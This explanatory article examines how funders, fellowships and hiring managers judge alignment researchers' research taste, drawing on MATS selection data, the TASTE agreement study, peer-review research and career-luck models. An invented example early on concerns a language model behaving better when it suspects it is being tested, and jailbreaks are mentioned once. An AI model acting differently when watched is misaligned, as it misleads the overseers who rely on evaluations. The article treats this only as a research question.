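# How funders and hiring managers assess alignment researchers' taste

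## What research taste is and who has to judge it

Research taste is a researcher's judgment about which problems, experiments and explanations are worth pursuing. It differs from skill in carrying out a project, since someone can write clean code, run every experiment correctly and still spend a year on a question whose answer changes nothing. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, employers, fellowship programmes and funders all look for taste, and they often have to judge it in people who have published very little.

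An invented case shows the difference. Anna and Ben are equally good engineers, and both want to know whether a language model behaves better when it recognises that someone is testing it. Anna runs the model on five existing safety benchmarks and marks every answer in which the model mentions a test. It behaves well in 90% of the marked answers and in 70% of the rest. Ben writes two versions of each of forty tasks, identical except that one contains giveaways, such as an obviously made-up company name. He spends the first afternoon checking whether the giveaways make the model suspect a test, and will drop the design if they don't. Then he compares the model's behaviour on the two versions of each task.

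Anna has more data, but her result has at least two possible explanations. The model may behave better because it has noticed the test, or the prompts that look most like tests may also contain the crudest requests, which the model would refuse anyway. Ben keeps the request the same, so he can attribute any difference in behavior to the giveaways, and he also learns something if there is no difference. Most researchers would probably credit Ben with the better taste. Still, Anna's survey is a reasonable first look if nobody yet knows how often models mention tests, and an assessor who sees only the finished result may not know what she knew when she chose the survey.

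Such choices compound. If a project depends on five of them, a researcher who gets each one right 90% of the time will get all five right 59% of the time, compared with 17% for a researcher who gets each one right 70% of the time.

Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind on interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), uses "research taste" for all the open-ended decisions in a project, from which problem to choose to which finding to report. He breaks it into four parts. Intuition is the quick sense that a result is exciting or suspicious, like the unease Ben might feel on seeing Anna's 90%. A conceptual framework is the knowledge that lets a researcher explain that unease, such as an understanding of how a prompt's wording affects a model. The strategic picture covers what the field needs, what others have already tried and whether anything important depends on the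 answer. Conviction is the belief in a direction that keeps someone going when the first ten pairs of prompts fail.

Conviction is a difficult part of taste to assess. Nanda warns that people generally acquire it well before their intuitions justify it, so a candidate who confidently defends a research direction may have good taste or may not have seen enough of their favourite ideas fail.

He also argues that taste develops slowly because feedback is slow, whatever the role of talent or teaching. A researcher may find out within hours or days that an experiment was poorly designed, but may need months or years to find out that a problem was a poor choice, and even then may not know whether the idea, the execution or bad luck was to blame. Someone two years into a career has therefore had hundreds of chances to learn which plot to make next and perhaps two or three to learn which problem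 to choose. An assessor can expect junior candidates to show good judgment about plots and experiments long before they show it about problems, and evidence of the first is only weak evidence of the second.

### The people who judge it

MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs early-career AI safety researchers with senior mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Research taste emerged as perhaps the most essential skill and the most elusive. The interviewees used the term to mean the ability to spot promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. They also expected AI to make taste matter more and, within two to five years, to reduce demand for junior people who mainly execute.

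A hiring manager at a laboratory or research nonprofit decides whether someone joins a team, usually for an open-ended period. Judging by those interviews, the main harm from a bad hire is the supervision time it takes up. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so a recruit who needs constant steering uses time that the organisation cannot replace, even when it has money to spare. Many organisations therefore hire only people who need little supervision, which makes independent judgment close to a requirement.

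Fellowship mentors take on a smaller commitment. A MATS mentor chooses a few people for a project of 10 to 12 weeks and, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, meets each of them for at least an hour a week. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, plus housing and meals. A poor choice costs roughly that much, and it takes up the mentor's time and a place that another applicant would have filled. The fellowship ends after three months unless the fellow wins an extension.

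A grant investigator judges the plan and the person together when deciding whether to fund a project and how much to give. At Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, each grantmaker working on global catastrophic risks is responsible for an average of more than $10 million a year, according to its *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. Coefficient Giving reported that its technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025. A bad grant wastes money and some of the grantee's working life. Too much caution also does harm. Grantmakers are scarce, and a member of the funder's staff writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that millions of dollars can go unspent for another year when nobody has time to investigate.

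All these assessors get lopsided feedback. They watch the people they chose, so they eventually notice some of their bad picks, but they rarely learn how the people they turned down would have done with the same job, mentor or funding. An assessor with a long record of successful hires may have excellent judgment, or may have had such a strong pool of candidates that almost any choice would have worked.

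### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS is the alignment programme with the most detailed public data on how it selects participants. Nearly all of that data comes from MATS (2026), a collection of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026 and posted at a public web address with no named author. It was apparently made for MATS, since it uses application records and mentors' private ratings and ends with recommendations for the next cohort.

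MATS confirms the outline of the unsigned analysis elsewhere. It announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026 and described a multi-stage admissions process. In its advice to applicants, it puts its selection rate at about 4–7%. The detailed counts and statistics appear to come only from the unsigned analysis.

That summer, MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, in three stages. In earlier rounds, each "stream" (a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda) had screened its own applicants.

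At stage 1, applicants described their background and motivation and picked broad research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. At stage 2, language models graded applicants' materials against written rubrics. For the empirical track, by far the largest, MATS combined the grades into a composite score weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. It discounted research experience from other fields, so top marks for research in a distant subject counted for only 60% of their value. The composite largely determined who advanced. At stage 3, applicants chose particular streams, and the mentors reviewed their applications, invited some applicants to interviews or work tests, and drew up ranked lists.

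The counts below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Point reached | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed stage 1 | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentors (stage 3) | 804 | 36.5% |
| Went further with at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. The text of the analysis gives the number reaching mentors as about 600, which fits only the empirical track's count of 638.

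The analysis mostly tries to predict whether an applicant is "Ranked", and one favourable stream is enough to earn that outcome, which can matter a good deal. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an application to nine streams in the following round, which had the same sequence of stages. Eight rejected the application and the ninth made an offer.

Competition has increased. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment from its leadership, *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Completed applications rose from 878 for its seventh cohort to 2,210 for its tenth (summer 2026), according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, whose counts include a few duplicates.

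Where the analysis's written commentary conflicts with its tables, the tables are safer to rely on. The clearest case is MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, which describes the lowest-scoring applicants at stage 3 as having almost no chance and recommends a hard cut-off around the 30th to 40th percentile. In the accompanying table, streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth and 30% of the third-lowest. The bottom four tenths supplied 33 of the 130 ranked applicants, so a cut-off at the 40th percentile would have removed a quarter of the people mentors wanted. Some of those 33 had probably been sent to mentors despite low scores, through side routes that MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes.

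### Four terms for reading selection data

Predictive validity is how closely a score given at selection tracks performance measured later. Suppose a programme tests fifty people, admits all of them and has supervisors rate their work a year later. If the high scorers mostly earn the high ratings, the test has high predictive validity. Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. It depends on the outcome being predicted, so a test that predicts publications may not predict good supervision at all.

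AUC (short for "area under the curve") suits outcomes with only two values, such as ranked or not ranked. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. If two successful applicants scored 9 and 6, and two unsuccessful ones scored 7 and 3, the successful applicant has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

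MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite has an AUC of 0.82 across all 1,683 empirical applicants, but 0.68 among the 791 who applied to streams (a looser count than the 638 above). The 0.82 is partly circular, because most applicants with low composites never reached a mentor who could rank them.

The lower figure is also distorted, by range restriction. Once MATS had removed most low scorers, the remaining applicants differed less on the composite, so it was less useful for telling them apart. A mathematics exam that separates strong from weak pupils across a school will likewise barely separate the members of its olympiad team, since they all did well on it. So 0.68 probably understates how well the score would sort an unfiltered pool, while 0.82 overstates it. Finding the true figure would require sending a random sample of low scorers to mentors.

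MATS mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and alignment with the programme's mission. If these four ratings were unrelated, any single underlying factor would account for about a quarter of the variation. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that one factor accounts for between 60% and 69%, depending on the cohort. It attributes this to a halo effect, in which a general impression influences ratings of separate qualities. For example, a mentor who is delighted by how fast a fellow produces results may also rate that fellow's knowledge of AI safety highly, having seen little of it. But good researchers may also tend to be good at several things at once, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a mentor's ratings mostly reflect an overall judgement of the fellow. None of the four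 ratings is for research taste, so even predicting them perfectly wouldn't show how well anyone had predicted taste.

A test can predict who gets selected without predicting who does well. In the three MATS cohorts before summer 2026, applicants took a standard programming test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the scores predicted admission fairly well, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. Among the fellows whom mentors later rated, however, the correlations between test score and mentor rating were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02.

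MATS takes this as strong grounds for dropping the test as a selection score. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because only admitted fellows have ratings and the test helped to admit them. This restricts the range of scores, which weakens the correlation. Fellows admitted despite low scores probably had other strengths, which weakens it further. Each cohort also had only 57 to 71 fellows with both a test score and a rating. The test may still screen out people who could not have done the work at all, but among those admitted, higher scores did not predict better ratings.

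The same caution applies to the composite score. The analysis predates the June start of the summer 2026 programme and contains no mentor ratings for that cohort, so its AUCs of 0.82 and 0.68 measure only how well the score predicted which applicants mentors chose.

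## How far experts agree about good research ideas

Predicting which applicants mentors will choose is useful only if the mentors choose well. To check whether they do, an assessor needs a separate standard for good research. The obvious standard is whether a project turned out to matter, but in alignment it can take years to find out.

People who study research taste have tried several substitute standards for judging ideas. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations to train one AI model to judge research ideas and another to propose them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) takes proposals that AI models wrote from a 2025 snapshot of the literature and measures how closely they match what the same research communities published in 2026. Both standards favour popular work, so an important project that nobody took up would count as a miss. However, experts who reviewed the *IdeaTaste* proposals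 blind gave the lowest marks to ideas with no human counterpart, so probably few of those were good ideas that researchers had overlooked. Mentor ratings and long-run careers are other possible standards, but they become available only months or decades after the choice.

Checking whether experts agree takes little time, since it requires only a few experienced researchers and a set of proposals. The check is better at exposing bad judgment than at confirming good judgment. If two researchers prefer different proposals, one of them must be wrong, unless the proposals are equally good. But agreement doesn't show that both are right, because they may have been influenced by the same fashion.

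### The TASTE study

The most direct evidence from alignment comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). *TASTE* was designed to test whether AI models can judge safety research, and it used human preferences as the answer key because the hardest questions have no other.

The study started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety research. The model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have inspired these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. After several rounds of filtering, 45 questions remained, with three short proposals each.

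Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience judged the proposals, with four researchers to each question. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical language model idea) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher) and rated their own confidence. They had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, about six minutes each. They then split into pairs, spent an hour discussing the same 15 and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, because discussion would have brought partners' views closer together.

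| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The researchers' first impressions agreed barely more often than the 50% expected by chance. Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion, and improved only for the confident judgments, which made up about a fifth of the total. The 68% figure comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points either way. Still, discussion seems to have done more than average out random errors, because agreement stayed at 57% when Baig and colleagues simply averaged the two partners' original scores.

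The final test includes only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. No proposal appears more than ten times. On the resulting 92 pairs, which cover 50 proposals, the other researchers agreed with the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time. This figure is an estimate because most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, which different people had often scored. The calculation therefore draws one outside researcher's score for each proposal and checks which is higher. On the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

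The recorded discussions help explain why people disagreed. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
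| The text confused both researchers | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or missing background, which a careful selection panel could mostly fix. The top two causes (44%) are closer to differences in taste. In one case, a researcher favoured a study of whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces, as a simple and necessary first step. Their partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred a more original proposal. They understood each other's reasoning but kept their original rankings.

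The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the answer key on 60% of the pairs. The other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs written for different questions, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. The models did poorly partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to. The comparison with people is slightly uneven, since the researchers behind the 77% figure had discussed the proposals with a partner and the models had not.

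Low agreement can hide real differences in quality. In a side experiment without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers compared model-written proposals with paraphrased human ones and preferred each about half the time. They also agreed with one another only about half the time, so Baig and colleagues attributed the tie mostly to noise.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, that two assessors each pick it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree if both are right, which has probability p², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². So:

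agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two experts are each right 80% of the time, for example, they agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. Conversely, if their agreement rate is *a*, the probability that each is right is *p* = ½(1 + √(2*a* − 1)).

| Agreement | Accuracy of each assessor, if mistakes are independent | Highest possible average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (all first impressions) | 62% | 76.5% |
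| 68% (confident, after discussion) | 80% | 84% |
| 77% (the 92 pairs kept) | 87% | 88.5% |

The last column assumes that both assessors are right whenever they agree, but not that their judgments are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Agreement therefore sets an upper limit on accuracy but no useful lower limit, since two independent assessors who are each right only 20% of the time also agree 68% of the time.

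Shared bias is the main reason to distrust the middle column. For example, two assessors might both prefer whichever proposal is on a fashionable topic, and guess when the topic doesn't decide it. If half of all pairs contain one fashionable proposal, and it is the better one only half the time, the assessors will agree on all of those pairs and half of the rest. The formula will convert this 75% agreement into an accuracy of 85%, although each assessor is right only 50% of the time. The ten researchers in TASTE all came from MATS or Constellation, an AI safety research centre, so they may well share some opinions about what matters. One of them also supplied 38 of the 92 answers in the key.

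The filtering also inflates the figures. The 77% covers only pairs with a large gap and a confident judge, but someone choosing between two good applicants has to decide even when the gap is small or they feel unsure. Baig and colleagues also tested their filters on the same data that produced the final estimate, which tends to make such estimates too high.

Some features of the study, however, would tend to lower agreement. Researchers had only six minutes to judge each proposal, and some were working outside their specialism. The proposals were also fairly similar in quality, with nearly three-quarters of all scores being 2 or 3, and small differences are harder to agree about. The 53% figure is imprecise too, with a margin of error from roughly 48% to 58%, which is compatible with an accuracy of anything from 50% to 70%.

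### How this compares with peer review

Low agreement is common when scientists judge one another's work. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a tenth of their submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each rejected about half the papers that the other accepted (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and got similar results. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and each again rejected about half of those the other accepted (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

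The two committees agreed on 77% of papers in 2021. Agreement on the final, filtered TASTE pairs was also 77%, but the figures aren't equivalent. Both committees rejected most papers, so random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have agreed 65% of the time. The committees' agreement was about 35% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, compared with 54% for the TASTE pairs and only 6% for the researchers' first impressions.

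The two 2021 committees agreed least about which papers were the very best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, about 3% of submissions each, and only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that making the conference more selective would make it more arbitrary. Programmes that accept one applicant in twenty may have the same problem.

Grant reviewers also agree more about weak applications than about strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81–82% of the time for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the highest-scoring ones. Greater expertise made no difference. Chance explains some of this gap, because when reviewers judge few applications worth funding, two of them will agree by chance more often on a rejection than on an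 approval.

Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for how strict each reviewer was, about half the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Seven years later, they compared the scores with citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the two had almost no correlation (0.05), but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones. The weak correlation is probably due in part to the narrow range of scores among accepted papers, which had all scored fairly well, and citations are a crude measure of value.

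They also warn against treating agreement as a goal in itself. Two committees that accepted papers based on the length of their reference lists would agree with each other but judge the papers badly. If mistakes are unavoidable, some variety among judges at least keeps the same kind of work from being rejected every time.

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports that 43 reviewers who rated 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed no agreement about their quality. A proposal's outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on its content. But the NIH had already funded all 25. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) shows that reliability, the correlation between different reviewers' scores for the same proposal, can easily be zero when a sample contains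 only strong proposals. When Erosheva and colleagues used the full range of applications to the NIH and another reviewing body, their estimates rose above 0.6, which they consider good agreement.

Experts can often separate strong proposals from weak ones but struggle to rank the strong ones. Averaging scores from more reviewers makes the ratings more reliable. In the studies listed by Erosheva and colleagues that included unfunded proposals, a single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.14 to 0.41, while averages over about two to four reviewers reached 0.25 to 0.68. Choosing reviewers more carefully may help less. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another mostly had little or no effect on disagreement.

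### When the ideas meet experiments

Experts can agree about an idea and still be wrong about whether it will work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this by having researchers carry out 43 ideas for research on language models that experts had already rated. Human researchers had proposed 19 of the ideas, and an AI system had generated the other 24. Each idea was assigned at random to a researcher interested in the topic. These researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and wrote short papers, which new reviewers rated without knowing where the ideas had come from.

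On a ten-point scale, the average overall score of the AI ideas fell from 5.4 before the work to 3.4 after it, while that of the human ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0. The final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the comparison is out of date.

For an assessor, it matters more how closely ideas' scores before the work was done tracked their scores afterwards, which Si and colleagues report in an appendix. For overall quality, the correlation was 0.16 among the human ideas and −0.09 among the AI ideas. The human ideas' average scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed, but the ideas that experts had rated highest did not reliably score highest afterwards.

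The written reviews suggest why. People judging an idea on paper often assumed the method would work and rated how exciting that would be. Once they had results, they marked projects down for small improvements, missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs. In one case, reviewers had been enthusiastic about a plan to have native speakers judge a model's answers. The researcher running the project used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced human evaluation in the same way for five other AI ideas, but leaving out all six did not change the main findings.

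These correlations are uncertain. With only 19 human ideas, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. A correlation close to 1 was also unlikely because the final scores are themselves expert opinions. When two NeurIPS committees read the same papers, their average scores had a correlation of only 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. The ideas were also all about ways of prompting language models, where it may be unusually hard to guess what will work without trying it. Even so, an expert's enthusiasm for a written proposal seems to be weak evidence that the project will succeed, and an assessor may learn more from a pilot experiment that takes a few hours than from another reader's opinion.

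## Reading judgment from a researcher's past work

A finished project is better evidence than a proposal in one respect, because someone has already tried the idea. But an assessor looking for taste needs to know how the researcher chose their projects, and a publication list only shows how those projects turned out. Two students can coauthor a paper even if one spotted the question and the other carried out the supervisor's instructions.

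### Reconstructing the choices

For each of a few important projects, an assessor can ask who chose the problem, what else that person could have worked on at the time, what they expected to find, what they abandoned and why, and whether anyone has since built on the result. The argument for asking these questions is that the answers can supply information that publication lists leave out, but no published study seems to have tested the five together.

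Suppose Clara applies for a job with one well-cited paper, on which she is the second of four authors. It describes a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and flags when the model is lying. Clara explains that her supervisor proposed the probe and the first author built it. Her idea was to try it on short stories, where a model writes false sentences without deceiving anyone. The probe flagged most of the stories, so it was detecting falsehood rather than lying, and the group redesigned it. An assessor can therefore treat the story test as evidence of Clara's taste, but not the topic, which is evidence of her supervisor's.

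Co-authors can confirm an account like this, but dated messages or planning documents are better evidence. Author order may not help. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, points out that papers in his field of theoretical computer science list authors alphabetically, so hiring committees already struggled to work out what each author had done.

A strong supervisor can make a whole group of students appear to have good taste. If half the projects in a lab succeed whoever works on them, a student's success there shows little until the assessor compares it with her labmates' results. Projects she chose without the supervisor, such as a side project or her first project after leaving, are more informative, even if they are smaller.

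The assessor should judge a choice against the options the researcher had at the time. When Clara suggested the story test, her group was about to spend two months enlarging its dataset. The test would take an afternoon and might show that the dataset was useless, so it was clearly worth doing first.

Asking about alternatives also helps an assessor judge papers on fashionable topics, where even ordinary work attracts readers and citations. If lie detection became popular just after Clara's paper appeared, the paper might have 200 citations while equally good work on a quieter topic has 20. Comparing it with other lie detection papers from the same few months removes most of that advantage. But it also removes any credit for entering the topic early, which may have been good judgment, so the assessor should find out why the group expected the topic to matter.

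People often misremember what they expected once they know the answer. So a message in which Clara gave a 70% chance that the probe would flag the stories is better evidence than her recollection that she had always suspected it. A single prediction proves little, but if she has written down several dozen, an assessor can check whether about seven in ten of her 70% predictions came true.

Knowing what someone expected also helps to separate a good decision from good luck. For example, a researcher might have to choose between two six-month projects. One has a 20% chance of producing a result worth 10 points and otherwise produces nothing. The other has a 90% chance of producing a result worth 1 point. The risky project is worth 2 points on average and the safe one 0.9, so the risky one is the better choice, although it fails four times out of five. An assessor who looks only at results will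 usually prefer a researcher who chose the safe one. The assessor can correct for this by asking what odds the researcher gave and why, but still has to judge whether 20% was realistic.

Abandoned projects rarely appear on a CV. For example, Clara spent three weeks trying to repair the original probe and stopped when her best repair failed on a fresh set of stories. To assess her judgment, it helps to know how long she continued after the evidence suggested the repairs wouldn't work, and whether she had decided beforehand what would make her stop. A candidate who has never abandoned a project may have chosen very well, but may also have avoided risks or finished projects that weren't worth finishing.

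Finally, two other groups now use Clara's stories to test their own probes. Use by people with no connection to the authors is better evidence of judgment than a citation count, because a paper can be cited many times without anyone relying on it. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, describes a model in which scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references. Real researchers are presumably more discerning, but they do sometimes copy references when writing in a hurry.

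### Cases from the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) gives fund managers' reasons for a round of 27 grants, along with their doubts. The fund supports work on catastrophic risks, and many of its grants go to individuals.

One grant of $35,000 went to John Wentworth, an independent researcher who had published many articles on the AI Alignment Forum. He wanted to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that AI models will learn many of the same concepts as people because those concepts reflect real patterns in the world. Four of the six fund managers gave the grant the highest possible score, one scored it lower and one didn't score it. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the reasons, was excited by the project but would have supported it even if he hadn't been. He argued that researchers who have shown they can do good work should have "a sort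 of tenure", so that they feel free to pursue ideas that others find unpromising.

Wentworth's judgment was unusually easy to read from his record because he worked independently and presumably chose most of his own problems. But Hubinger's account doesn't mention any projects Wentworth dropped or predictions he made. The evidence that his past work was good is the opinion of Hubinger and two researchers at MIRI, an institute that worked on similar theoretical questions. Tenure of this kind also depends on having enough past work to rule out luck, and few applicants have as much as Wentworth did.

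Adam Gleave, another manager, assessed two people whose publications were mostly outside AI safety. Adam Shimi had a doctorate in distributed computing, and his papers in that field had only six citations. This was Gleave's main concern, but he didn't know the field well enough to judge the papers, so he relied mostly on Shimi's recent writing about AI, especially a literature review he had found useful. The other applicant, an anonymous doctoral student, was joint first author of a paper in *Science* on government measures against COVID-19. Gleave was impressed, since few machine learning students publish there, but he thought that the topical subject had helped and that the student might find the achievement hard to repeat.

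Tegan McCaslin's case comes closest to an assessment of taste separate from results. The fund had already funded two of her projects, which compared bird brains with primate brains and biological evolution with deep learning. Daniel Eth thought both projects had too few data points to support strong conclusions. He still recommended another $80,401, partly because McCaslin had chosen important questions that academics and others were neglecting, which made him more optimistic about her future choices.

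Hubinger also supported a $3,273 grant to David Reber, who planned to build a working demonstration of a theory by Michael Cohen. Hubinger had mixed feelings about the project, but Cohen had a strong record, and Hubinger extended the tenure argument to Reber because the two would work together. This may have been a sensible way to spend a small sum, but Cohen's record is evidence of Cohen's taste rather than Reber's. Marc-Everin Carauleanu had little record in AI safety, and Hubinger inferred good research taste from a proposal on the evolution of altruism. Si and colleagues' results suggest that this is weak evidence, though the grant was only $2,491.

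Outsiders often can't check such judgments. A commenter in *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest* noticed that most of the independent AI safety researchers the fund supported in two 2019 rounds had little or no online presence. Such applicants may have no public work to read, so an assessor has to ask them for drafts, notes and abandoned work.

### How much of a scientific career is luck

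*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to separate luck from ability. It covers 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least 20 years, and counts the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Most physicists published theirs in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because of how many papers they wrote at each stage. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale forced him to retire.

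If someone will eventually write 50 papers, and each is equally likely to be their most cited, there is a 90% chance that the most-cited one won't be among the first five. The lack of a big success so far is therefore weak evidence against a junior candidate.

The size of a person's successes is more predictable than their timing. Sinatra and colleagues model a paper's citations as

citations = *Q* × *p*

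where *Q* is a fixed number for each scientist and *p* is luck, drawn afresh for each paper. On a logarithmic scale, *Q* has a variance of 0.21 and luck a variance of 0.93, so differences between people account for about 18% of the variation. A physicist whose *Q* is one standard deviation above average can expect about 1.6 times the usual number of citations, while a paper whose luck is one standard deviation above average gets about 2.6 times as many. *Q* was also stable. Among 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, 95% had no more difference between the first and second halves of their careers than chance would produce.

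The model doesn't support treating *Q* as a measure of taste, because it assumes that everyone draws projects from the same pool of luck and doesn't account for skill in choosing problems. If some physicists do choose better problems, they will get a higher *Q*, but so will physicists who carry out their projects better or work at famous institutions. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics would be the same if *Q* reflected such factors, although they found that leaving out any one collaborator made little difference.

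The stability of *Q* is also hard to reconcile with Nanda's view that taste improves slowly with feedback, since better taste should make later papers more successful. Perhaps researchers do most of their learning within their first few papers, or perhaps citations are too crude a measure to show it.

Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, argues that *Q* measures marketing ability more than quality. He estimated from the published graphs that the sample contained 25 Nobel laureates and about 2,890 other physicists. Only five of the laureates were among the 25 physicists with the highest *Q*, a weak correlation of 0.19. Still, 25 physicists picked at random would include 0.2 laureates on average, so *Q* did more than 20 times better than chance. Simkin's evidence about marketing comes mostly from books, films and similar products, where popularity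 has little to do with ratings, and it may not carry over to physics. His later citation-copying model challenges *Q* more directly, because simulations of an upgraded version gave results similar to those that Sinatra and colleagues had explained with *Q*.

*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) reports a similar mixture of random timing and a stable personal factor, *Q*, in film, music and books. But *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) reports that people's best works tend to come close together, as though their *Q* had risen for a while. A recent run of good papers may therefore predict the next paper better than a career average does.

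Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, studied programmers who publish software packages and measured each programmer's success by how many other packages came to depend on their work. The timing of the biggest success was again close to random. In their main analysis, a stable personal factor explained about a fifth of the tendency for one success to predict another, and momentum that faded explained the rest. The personal factor's share is uncertain, because other ways of handling a gap in the data put it anywhere from about a third to 100%.

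Their results on short records are more useful to an assessor. They split each programmer's work into two random halves and checked whether people who did well in one half also did well in the other. The correlation was 0.29 among programmers with at least three projects and 0.53 among those with at least ten. Many applicants for alignment jobs have fewer than ten finished projects, so even an honest reading of their records will be unreliable.

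### Adjusting for a short record

Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which means moving a person's record towards the average for their field. The shorter the record, the further it moves. Suppose that 20% of projects in a field are hits, by some standard that the assessor has fixed in advance, and that this average deserves as much weight as ten past projects. The assessor then adds ten imaginary projects, two of them hits, to everyone's record:

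estimated hit rate = (hits + 2) / (projects + 10)

| Record | Observed hit rate | Estimated hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hits in 5 projects | 0% | 13% |
| 1 hit in 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 hits in 5 | 60% | 33% |
| 6 hits in 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 12 hits in 20 | 60% | 47% |

If one candidate has three hits in five projects and another has one, their observed hit rates differ by 40 percentage points, but their estimated long-run rates differ by only 13. Under these assumptions, there is still about an 81% chance that the candidate with three hits has the higher long-run rate.

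The weight of ten reflects how much researchers differ. If they differ a lot, a short record is more informative and the average should have less weight. With a weight of five, the gap between the two candidates would be 20 points, and with a weight of 20 it would be 8. As a rough check, Sinatra and colleagues' variances imply a weight of a little over nine if a hit is a paper in the top fifth by citations. But all of their physicists had worked in the profession for at least 20 years, and a pool of job applicants probably varies more, which would justify a somewhat lower weight.

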